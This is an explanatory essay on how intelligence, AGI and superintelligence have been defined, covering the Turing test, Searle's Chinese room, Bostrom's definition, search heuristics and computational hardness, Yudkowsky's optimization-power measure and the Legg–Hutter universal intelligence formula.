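# Defining Intelligence, AGI and Superintelligence

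## Where the three levels of AI come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Writers on the future of AI commonly sort these machines into three levels. Narrow AI performs one task or a small set of tasks, no matter how well it performs them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. As of December 2026, narrow AI is widely used, nobody has built a superintelligence, and researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists.

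All three levels depend on the word "intelligence", which has no agreed meaning. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, mentions a paper in which the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than seventy definitions from science and engineering. Kurzgesagt, which makes animated science videos, says most definitions center on learning and problem solving. Writers on AI have mostly worked from those two abilities.

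An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Its environment is whatever it acts on and gets feedback from, including its assigned task. For a chess program, the observations are positions on the board, the actions are legal moves, the goal is to win, and the environment is the board and the opponent. A model, in current usage, is a program that gets its abilities from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote, and a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks.

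A system's intelligence can refer to its performance, meaning how well it does a given task, or its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can handle. A system can be strong in one and weak in the other. A pocket calculator outperforms every human at long division but can do almost nothing else, while a ten-year-old can do thousands of things, most of them not very well. Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, proposed a formal definition that separates "generality of intelligence" from "degree of intelligence". The popular names for the levels don't distinguish the two as clearly, partly because people coined them decades apart and for different purposes.

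### Turing's game and Good's machine

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked whether machines can think, but dropped the question within a paragraph to avoid defining "machine" and "think". He observed that defining the words by how people use them would amount to taking an opinion poll. He instead proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. Later writers simplified the game to a judge trying to tell a machine from a person, and named it the Turing test.

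Turing's imitation game tests generality because the interrogator can ask about almost any field. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, a sum and a chess problem. He deliberately excluded physical traits because he did not want to penalize a machine for its appearance.

Turing's game cannot measure ability above human level. In his example, the player takes thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and then answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it suits the game, because a player that gave the right answer instantly would reveal itself as a machine. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. Failing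 the game therefore proves little about a machine, though passing counts in its favor. Machines have since passed versions of the game. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations.

Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described a machine that Turing's game could not detect. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.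 The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's definition requires a machine to surpass even the cleverest person at all intellectual activities, but his argument depends on only one of them, the design of machines. A system that was brilliant at AI research and hopeless at poetry or diplomacy would set off the same process. Whether such a system counts as "superintelligent" is partly a matter of wording, which is one reason people debating the levels and people debating what AI might do to the world often fail to address each other's points.

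### Strong, narrow and general

The term "strong AI" began as the name of a philosophical claim, though many people now use it to mean a high level of ability. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle distinguished two views of what computers contribute to the study of the mind. Weak AI is the view that the computer is a powerful tool that helps researchers state and test their hypotheses. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind and understands things. Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding any Chinese.

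Searle's distinction doesn't depend on how well the machine performs. He supposed that the answers of the man in the Chinese room were indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and still denied that there was any understanding of Chinese. In his view, a chess program and a machine that outthought all of humanity could both lack a mind, and a machine that performed poorly could in principle have one.

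Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist, kept Searle's term "strong AI" but defined it by breadth of ability instead of consciousness. In *Long Live AI*, an August 2005 *Forbes* essay quoted at length in *Advanced Human Intelligence* (Treder, 2005), he described strong AI as machine intelligence with the full range of human intelligence. Narrow AI was machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence for specific tasks, and his examples were programs already in daily use that route phone calls, land airplanes and diagnose heart disease. He estimated that 10 quadrillion calculations a second would match all the regions of the brain and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020, though he recognized that the hardware would not be enough without the right algorithms.

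This use of "strong AI" was older than the essay, and Goertzel wanted to avoid it when, around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and would later co-found the AI company DeepMind, came up with "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel admits that he did not love it, but he saw two problems with "strong AI". Its natural opposite, "weak AI", needlessly insulted people who had built some very good systems, and Searle had already used the phrase to mean something else. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, which psychologists infer from the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Goertzel remembers the book coming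 out in 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularizing of the term to 2007.

In the 1950s, the founders of AI hoped to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. By the 1990s, most of the field's visible successes were on single tasks such as chess. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, recounts in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that researchers who disliked this narrowing adopted the term "AGI" to return to the original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, considered the term "a pejorative". She thought it arbitrarily divided the field into people doing serious work and people wasting their time on games, but some of the work on games later helped the whole field advance.

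Legg and Goertzel did not know that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which discussed future arms races. Gubrud defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of people in nearly any industrial or military operation, such as running a mine, flying a plane or planning a battle. The systems did not have to copy the brain or be conscious.

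Gubrud also doubted that machines would stay at the human level for long. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability", he wrote, because a machine that could reason like a person would not get tired or distracted and would have direct access to calculators and databases. A factory could also make any number of copies without giving each one a twenty-year education. He expected real systems to take varied and unexpected forms, "bypassing human equivalence". If he was right, there may never be an AGI in the sense of a machine roughly as able as a person in all respects.

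### Superintelligence

The term "superintelligence", used for the top level, owes most to the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was at the London School of Economics when he first defined it. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creativity in science. The paper's later version, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, opens with the same definition. It covers any kind of hardware, including a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. In a 1998 FAQ, Bostrom added that the definition also leaves open whether the superintelligence is conscious, so it sets aside Searle's question, as Gubrud and Kurzweil did.

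Most people now quote the definition in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which requires an intellect to think far better than humans in "virtually all domains of interest". The 1997 version had "best human brains" in place of "humans". Bostrom has also used a wording closer to the earlier one. Wilks (2019), in a lecture critical of Bostrom's warnings about AI, quotes a version that refers to "the best current human minds" and to "many very general cognitive domains" rather than virtually all domains. A system could easily meet one of these definitions but not another.

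All the versions require breadth as well as performance. Wilks points out that breadth is necessary because computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess, and without this requirement every program that did so would count as a superintelligence.

### A machine that does not fit the ladder

Together, these terms give the standard picture of three levels of AI. The clearest example of the lowest level is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in May 1997. Deep Blue ran on chips that its engineers had built for chess. It examined about 200 million positions a second, scored them with a formula that strong players had helped to tune, and picked the move that led to the best position it could force. Its performance at chess was superhuman, but it had almost no generality and could not have played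 a game of checkers.

Deep Blue also shows that the three levels combine two measures, breadth and performance. Moving from narrow AI to AGI adds breadth, though a narrow system may already be far better than people at its own task. Moving from AGI to superintelligence keeps the breadth and adds performance. Combining the two measures did little harm in 1997, the year of the Kasparov match, Gubrud's paper and Bostrom's first definition, because every working system was clearly narrow.

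A frontier model of 2026 is much harder to classify. A single model writes working software, proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, and advises people on their contracts and their health, so Kurzweil's phrase "specific tasks" describes it badly. But it fails at things that most people find easy. It may misread a simple picture, answer a question correctly but miss it when it is reworded slightly, or make up a fact instead of answering "I don't know."

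Part of this is Moravec's paradox, which dates from 1988. Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. The usual examples are physical, such as a robot struggling with a doorknob while a computer does advanced mathematics. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That change removed physical tasks such as opening doors from the definitions, but not the tasks with pictures and reworded questions, which anyone would count as cognitive.

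Researchers say a system has a jagged profile when its abilities are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. None of the three levels fits such a system well. It is too broad to be narrow AI, its gaps count against calling it AGI on any strict reading of "most or all cognitive tasks", and on some tasks it already does what people expected only of a superintelligence. Its classification depends on which tasks are counted, which people it is compared with, and whether great strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

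Theorists of computation define intelligence as a general capacity to reach goals and try to score every agent on a single scale. Other researchers look at how quickly a system learns a new skill. They think the skills it already has show little, since training can supply almost any skill in advance. A group that draws on psychology tests machines on the known abilities of the human mind, one at a time. AI companies often define AGI by the work a system can do, as OpenAI's charter does. Some critics reject the levels altogether. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley, told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems call for different abilities, some of which interfere with each other.

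## Intelligence as solving problems with limited computation

The founders of AI mostly treated intelligence as the ability to solve problems. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, called it the ability to solve hard problems. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, called it "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes strength, money and luck, which also help people achieve goals. In his 1989 lecture *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy described the field's goal as machines more capable than humans at solving problems and achieving goals.

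Minsky's definition depends on what counts as hard. He suspected that people use "intelligence" for whichever problem-solving processes they don't yet understand, so a feat stops looking intelligent once they understand it. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, gave a fuller account of what a problem is and what makes one solver better than another.

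### Searching for a solution

Newell and Simon write in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* that a solver has a problem when it can recognize a solution but can't immediately produce one. A problem has a starting situation, a goal, and a set of allowed moves that turn one situation into another. The situations together make up the problem space, and solving the problem means finding a path through it from the start to the goal. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess can recognize checkmate, but neither people nor machines at the time had a method that produced winning moves directly.

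Real solvers can't try everything, because the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If each situation allows three moves, there are 9 sequences of two moves and about 3.5 billion sequences of twenty. A solver that could try them all would not need to be clever, but one with limited time has to try the promising ones early. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence for such a system consists in "making wise choices of what to do next".

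Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One way to solve it is to guess numbers for X and test each one. A competent pupil instead subtracts CX and B from both sides, divides by A − C, and reaches the answer without a wrong step. The pupil searches far less than the guesser but shows far more intelligence, so the amount of search can't be a measure of intelligence. Newell and Simon found the same pattern in chess, where programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches or more and grandmasters seldom examined over a hundred.

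Intelligence also helps only when a problem has a pattern to exploit. If the solutions are scattered at random, no solver can do better than luck. A burglar guessing the combination of a safe gains nothing from intelligence unless the owner chose something predictable, such as a birthday.

Newell and Simon thought brute force was an unpromising way to play good chess, though they knew of no theoretical reason it couldn't work. Twenty-two years later, Deep Blue beat Kasparov largely by brute force. By their standard, Kasparov was still the more intelligent player, because he played almost as well with a tiny fraction of the search. Since Deep Blue won anyway, people who mainly want to know what machines will be able to do may find that comparison irrelevant.

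### The eight-puzzle

The eight-puzzle is a three-by-three frame with eight numbered tiles and one empty square. A move slides a neighboring tile into the empty square, and the goal is to put the tiles in order. The tiles and the empty square have 362,880 possible arrangements, but sliding can reach only half of them from any given start, so the problem space has 181,440 positions.

In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a widely used textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig compared three ways of finding the shortest solution. The blind method, iterative deepening, tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until it reaches the goal. The other two methods use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a position is from the goal. At each step they extend the position with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves remaining.

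One heuristic counts the tiles that are out of place. The other, the "Manhattan distance", adds up how many squares each tile is from its destination, counting along rows and columns. In the textbook's sample puzzle, all eight tiles are out of place, so the first estimate is 8. The second is 18, and the shortest solution takes 26 moves. Neither estimate can be too high, which guarantees that the solution found is the shortest.

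Russell and Norvig ran the methods on 100 random puzzles of each length and averaged the number of positions each method generated:

| Moves in shortest solution | Blind search | Misplaced tiles | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 112 | 13 | 12 |
| 8 | 6,384 | 39 | 25 |
| 12 | 3,644,035 | 227 | 73 |
| 24 | not reported | 39,135 | 1,641 |

For puzzles of 12 moves, the Manhattan distance cut the work by a factor of about 50,000. Part of that gap arises because this kind of blind search keeps no record of where it has been. It generates the same positions over and over, so it can generate 3.6 million positions in a space that contains only 181,440. A blind search that remembered its positions would do much better but use more memory. The comparison between the two heuristics doesn't have this complication. The better one generated a third as many positions as the other at 12 moves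 and about a twenty-fourth as many at 24.

All three methods find equally short solutions, so they differ only in how much computation they use. The heuristics save computation by using knowledge about the puzzle. Each gives the exact number of moves needed in an easier version of it. The number of misplaced tiles is exact if a tile can jump straight to its place, and the Manhattan distance is exact if tiles can slide over one another. Armand Prieditis's program ABSOLVER (1993) derived heuristics automatically from the rules of a problem, including one for the eight-puzzle that was better than any people had found.

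A fair comparison also has to include the computation used to make the estimates. As Russell and Norvig point out, a program could get a perfect heuristic by running a full search every time it needed an estimate. It would then appear to go straight to the goal, even though the hidden searches took an enormous amount of computation.

### Why hardness matters

A modern computer can solve the eight-puzzle without a clever method, because the puzzle's 181,440 positions fit easily in memory. The fifteen-puzzle, the same game on a four-by-four board, has over 10 trillion positions, and larger boards have far more. Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how fast the work needed to solve it grows as the problem gets bigger. Roughly, a problem is computationally hard if there is strong reason to think that, whatever the method, the work grows too fast for any realistic computer to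 handle large cases.

A common example is the traveling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. The yes-or-no version, which asks whether any round trip is shorter than a given length, belongs to a large family of problems called NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem can be checked quickly, but nobody knows an efficient way to find one in every case. An efficient method for one problem in the family would give an efficient method for all of them. Most experts believe that no such method exists, though nobody had proved it by early December 2026. Ratner and Warmuth showed in 1986 that sliding-tile puzzles also belong to this family when the board can be any size and the question is whether the puzzle can be solved within a given number of moves.

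*"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, an essay on the site of the investment firm Pebblebed, argues that people who worry about AI should reason about hardness instead of intelligence. Hardness has an exact meaning and supports theorems, while "intelligence", according to the essay, has no technical definition and changes its meaning whenever somebody tries to fix one. The essay is right that hardness is better defined, but hardness is a property of problems, so it can't be used to tell which of two solvers is better. For example, the theorems about the traveling salesperson problem apply equally to an experienced route planner and to somebody who draws lines on a map at random.

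The planner still does much better, because the theorems are about exact answers in the worst cases. Real cities lie in clusters along roads, and a route 2% longer than the best one is usually good enough. Programs that exploit such patterns and accept slightly longer routes handle large routing problems every day.

This is why many theorists include a limit on resources in their definitions of intelligence. Given unlimited time and memory, blind search would solve every finite puzzle as well as the best heuristic does, so a solver's intelligence would make no difference. When computation is limited, some solvers find better answers than others with the same amount of it. The AI researcher Pei Wang, quoted in CeSIA's *Intelligence*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes intelligence as the capacity to adapt "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources".

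### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to put a number on success in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Suppose an agent prefers some outcomes to others. List all the possible outcomes, count how many are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, and work out how unlikely it would be to do that well by picking at random. The optimization power, in bits, is

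log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

On Yudkowsky's measure, an agent that gets the best of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. One that gets the fourth best scores 8 bits, because four outcomes are at least that good and 1,024 ÷ 4 is 256, or 2⁸. Each extra bit means reaching a set of outcomes half as large. Yudkowsky used logarithms because the raw odds quickly become too large to handle. For example, nobody could write down how many random shufflings of a book's letters it would take to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

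Solving the eight-puzzle means reaching one position out of 181,440, which is about 17.5 bits of optimization power. All three methods in the table get the same score, so optimization power alone doesn't show how much computation each one needed. Yudkowsky therefore proposed dividing it by the resources used. He counted memory and processing power among those resources, and objected to a suggestion that a machine's intelligence could be measured by how much of them it had. For the 12-move puzzles, dividing by the number of positions generated gives about 0.24 bits per position for the Manhattan-distance method, 0.08 for the misplaced-tiles method and 0.000005 for blind search.

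Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* soon found cases where the measure gives odd results. One of them, Toby, compared two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible outputs qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. In the second, the ten million bits must make a pleasant song when played as a music file. Far more outputs qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, but the task is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task only looks easy because people see the pattern at once. A solver that guessed at random, and learned only whether each guess had succeeded, would find it harder than the song.

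The reply is correct, but it implies that the bits measure the size of the target, while difficulty depends on the patterns that a solver can use. Dividing by resources makes this case worse, because the trivial program also uses very few resources. Richard Kennaway raised a related problem under MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*. A score in bits per second rises with the speed of the chip, but "you can't make a desk calculator intelligent by speeding it up a billionfold".

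Counting operations instead of seconds removes the effect of chip speed. The calculator and the program that repeats one bit would still score well on their own tasks, which is why Yudkowsky added breadth. His full definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", and neither program is cross-domain. He left open which domains to count and how much weight to give each. The Legg–Hutter measure is the best-known attempt to specify both.

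Other objections concerned power. A fool who learns the password to an abandoned bank account containing a fortune can bring about outcomes that Einstein couldn't, without being smarter than Einstein. A brilliant AI with no connection to the outside world would score almost nothing. McCarthy's "computational part" was meant to separate intelligence from power, but counting bits does so only if the agents being compared start with the same access and tools. The score also depends on the baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such measures, makes the baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which describes what would probably happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action.

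Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems, because nobody can list every possible outcome of, say, running a hospital. He offered the measure as an ideal to judge practical methods against.

### Prediction and steering

In later work with Nate Soares, Yudkowsky split intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering events toward a chosen outcome. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare intelligence to an engine. Rocket engines, electric motors and hamster muscles have almost nothing in common inside, but people call them all engines because of what they do. Likewise, the stock market predicts company earnings and Stockfish steers chess games toward checkmate, though neither works like a brain.

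The two kinds of work differ in how people can grade them. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of a blue sky. If the reward is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then honestly saying "80% blue, 20% gray" earns 0.68 on average, while saying "100% blue" earns 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If the reward is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast earns the most on average, and AI developers train language models with this rule. Because all predictions are checked against the same reality, good predictors with the same information end up making similar predictions.

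Steering has no such single standard, because it depends on the destination. Two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that training an AI to be more capable will make its predictions more accurate but won't automatically make it steer toward outcomes people would like.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, objects that this definition assumes its conclusion. If intelligence includes steering, then every sufficiently intelligent system is by definition an agent that acts on the world, when that should be a hypothesis about some machines. The review points out that an economist can understand markets without directing them, and that Google Maps can predict a commute but can't clear the traffic.

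Yudkowsky and Soares reply that very good prediction requires steering. To predict how some part of the physical world behaves, a scientist may have to design an experiment, notice halfway through that it needs stronger magnets, and change the plan. They also count deciding what to think about next as steering. The review answers that their argument shows only that systems which don't act will miss some predictions. For example, a weather model that could run experiments would forecast better, but it would not control the weather.

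The reviewer has the stronger argument about the definition. Choosing one's next thought is very different from pursuing goals in the world, and a definition can't establish that a machine will do the second because it does the first. But separating prediction from steering also makes the objection easier to answer, because it allows a system to be excellent at prediction and poor at steering. Whether machines will be good at both then depends on what people build, and the review's account of that is out of date. It described language models as "prediction without steering" and said that the parts of AI agents that set goals and plan were conventional, hand-designed software. Developers now train models directly on long tasks that require planning, and by December 2026 these models often finished software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more.

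There is also a reason to include steering that is unrelated to AI risk. It would be odd to call a person intelligent if they always foresaw the accident but never stepped out of the road. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) compares six definitions, including complex problem solving, learning efficiency and prediction. Prediction does well in the comparison but doesn't explain how predicting connects with behaving and benefiting, so Chen adds the ability to benefit from one's predictions.

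### Block's lookup table

All these definitions judge a system by what it achieves. In 1981 the American philosopher Ned Block described a machine meant to show that achievement isn't enough for intelligence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could take place within an hour and store them all in a machine. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints the next line. It could do well in Turing's game for the full hour just by looking up its replies. Block thought the machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

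The usual reply is that nobody could build such a table. If a judge has ten sensible choices for each word, which is a conservative estimate, the judge's first hundred words could run in 10^100 different ways, and the table would need a reply for each of them. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A real machine that can hold an open-ended conversation must therefore use a method that takes far less storage than looking up answers. Even a model that stored a hundred trillion numbers would have room for only a tiny fraction of the table, so it has to rely on patterns that apply across many conversations.

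Block had anticipated this and answered that his machine needed only to be conceivable. If intelligence just means behaving sensibly, a conceivable machine that behaves sensibly without any intelligence refutes the definition. His argument seems right against a purely behavioral definition, but it has much less force against one that counts resources, because the table needs more storage than the universe could supply. The table is the extreme case of the blind search in the eight-puzzle, with all the searching done in advance.

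The reply depends on the test being open-ended. A table that answers a fixed exam of a thousand questions needs only a thousand entries, and anyone with the answer key can build one. Good results on a benchmark are therefore weaker evidence of intelligence when the questions, or close copies of them, were available beforehand.

### The Chinese room

Searle raised a different doubt with his Chinese room, in which a man who doesn't understand Chinese gives perfect answers in it by following rules. Newell and Simon had proposed that a "physical symbol system", a machine that stores and manipulates symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Searle argued that manipulating symbols according to rules is never sufficient for understanding what they mean.

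Many of Searle's critics answer that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and the notes he makes as he works. The whole system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand English even though no single brain cell does. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know what the symbols meant. Defenders of the systems view think this reply assumes what it is meant to prove, because a man running such a program might contain a second mind whose thoughts he can't access.

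Other critics accept that the room doesn't understand Chinese but think that some computers could. One suggestion is to put the program in a robot with cameras and limbs, so that its word for "hamburger" has some connection to hamburgers. Searle answered that the camera signals would reach the man as more symbols he couldn't understand. Another suggestion is to have the program simulate every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man doing this by opening and closing valves on a huge set of water pipes, and thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes would understand anything.

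These answers all rest on the intuition that such a setup clearly lacks understanding, and limited computation gives some reason to distrust that intuition. If a language model performs a trillion arithmetic operations to produce one word, a man doing one operation a second would need more than 30,000 years per word. Daniel Dennett and other philosophers have argued that readers find the story persuasive partly because they imagine a man with a few slips of paper, and that nobody has reliable intuitions about a process on the real scale. This objection weakens Searle's argument but doesn't show that machines understand.

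People who forecast what AI will be able to do mostly set the question aside, because Searle's argument assumes the room's answers are perfect and so makes no prediction about performance. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the word "intelligence" to capabilities. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to their book, observes that an AI doing research thousands of times faster than the best scientists would change the world just as much if people agreed that it wasn't "truly intelligent". CeSIA likewise notes that a system doesn't have to be conscious to cause harm, and quotes the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna's advice to "talk about capabilities, not intelligence".

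It is reasonable to set aside the question of whether a machine has experiences when forecasting, but doing so in ethics would be a mistake, since the answer may determine how people ought to treat the machine. Some people also use "it doesn't really understand" to mean that a system will fail on unfamiliar problems. That is a claim about performance that researchers can test, but Searle's argument can't support it, because the man in the room never fails.

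## The Legg–Hutter measure: one scale for any agent

Yudkowsky left open which domains to count and how to weight them. A year earlier, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, then at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA, had proposed a way to settle both questions. Their measure counts every task that a computer could set and gives more weight to tasks that a shorter program can describe. The result is a single number for any agent, whether a person, a fly or a chess program.

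### From seventy definitions to one

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Some of them conflict. Anne Anastasi held that intelligence is a composite of several functions, not a single ability, while Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter looked for recurring features and found that most of the definitions describe an agent interacting with an environment, relate intelligence to success at some goal, and require the agent to adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into the definition that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

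The definition doesn't mention learning, reasoning or planning, because Legg and Hutter regard these as causes of success. An agent that couldn't learn would fail in unfamiliar environments, so learning still counts towards intelligence. An ability that humans lack would also count if it helped an agent succeed.

The agreement among experts is weaker support than it looks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) derived their definition from ten definitions by psychologists, which they chose because they thought the ten took a similar view. They also considered Anastasi's definition compatible with theirs because it mentions survival and advancement. But a single score makes sense only if different abilities can be added together, and her definition gives no reason to think they can.

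### The formula

*Universal Intelligence* turns the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E.

The symbol π stands for the agent. Mathematically, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. The formula doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent.

The letter μ stands for an environment, a similar rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent could receive next. A reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. Legg and Hutter used rewards because nobody can explain a goal in words to a dog or a simple program, but a trainer can reward either for the right behavior.

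Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two 50-cent coins. In each round the player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The observation is how the coins landed, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, a player who keeps count will eventually find a better guess.

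V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V always lies between 0 and 1. Without the cap, which of two agents is better could depend on when they are compared. If one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round, the first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. With the cap, rewards in each environment have to shrink or stop at some point, and how they do so determines how much early rewards matter.

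E is the set of all such environments that a computer could simulate. It includes games, puzzles and, as far as physicists know, anything that could happen in the physical world.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a description of it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas the results of a trillion coin flips almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the list itself can reproduce them. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity. Σ adds up the weighted rewards, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

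Legg and Hutter had to weight some environments more than others, because infinitely many environments can't all have the same positive weight. They favored simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, an intelligence test might ask for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and then gives 58. The expected answer is still 10, because adding 2 each time is the simpler rule. Giving simple environments more weight means that agents that prefer simpler rules score higher on average, even though they will sometimes be wrong.

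### A specialist and a generalist

A toy case with three environments shows how the formula works. The numbers are invented, and a real game of chess would take far more than 8 bits to describe.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 8 bits | 0.0039 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

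The specialist scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.0625 × 0.2 + 0.0039 × 1.0, or about 0.066. The generalist scores about 0.246. The specialist's perfect performance in environment C adds only 0.004 to its score because C has so little weight.

Like the three levels of AI, the Legg–Hutter measure combines breadth with performance, but its weights specify exactly how much one counts against the other. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learning program, which records the rewards that followed each action after each observation. It usually repeats the action that has brought the best rewards and picks at random one time in ten. The program would lose every game of chess to Deep Blue, but it scores higher on the measure because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

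Better learners score higher still. An agent can improve by remembering the last two rounds instead of one, or by looking ahead. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where an agent gets a small reward for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and a reward about sixteen times larger for sliding down. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance, while one that plans two steps ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter concede that for more complicated agents, it is usually hard to prove which one scores higher.

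The formula doesn't penalize agents for using more computation, although many theorists think limited resources are central to intelligence. Legg and Hutter call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if every real machine has limited resources, the definition doesn't need to mention them, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Nor, they add, would a rat with human abilities be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. That is a fair point about how people use the word, but ignoring computation means the measure can't distinguish a clever method from blind search when both have enough time to finish. Legg and Hutter accept this, and would give Block's giant lookup table a high score if it performed well in enough environments.

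### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The measure grew out of Hutter's earlier work on an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as one it might be in, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weighs each by its probability, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

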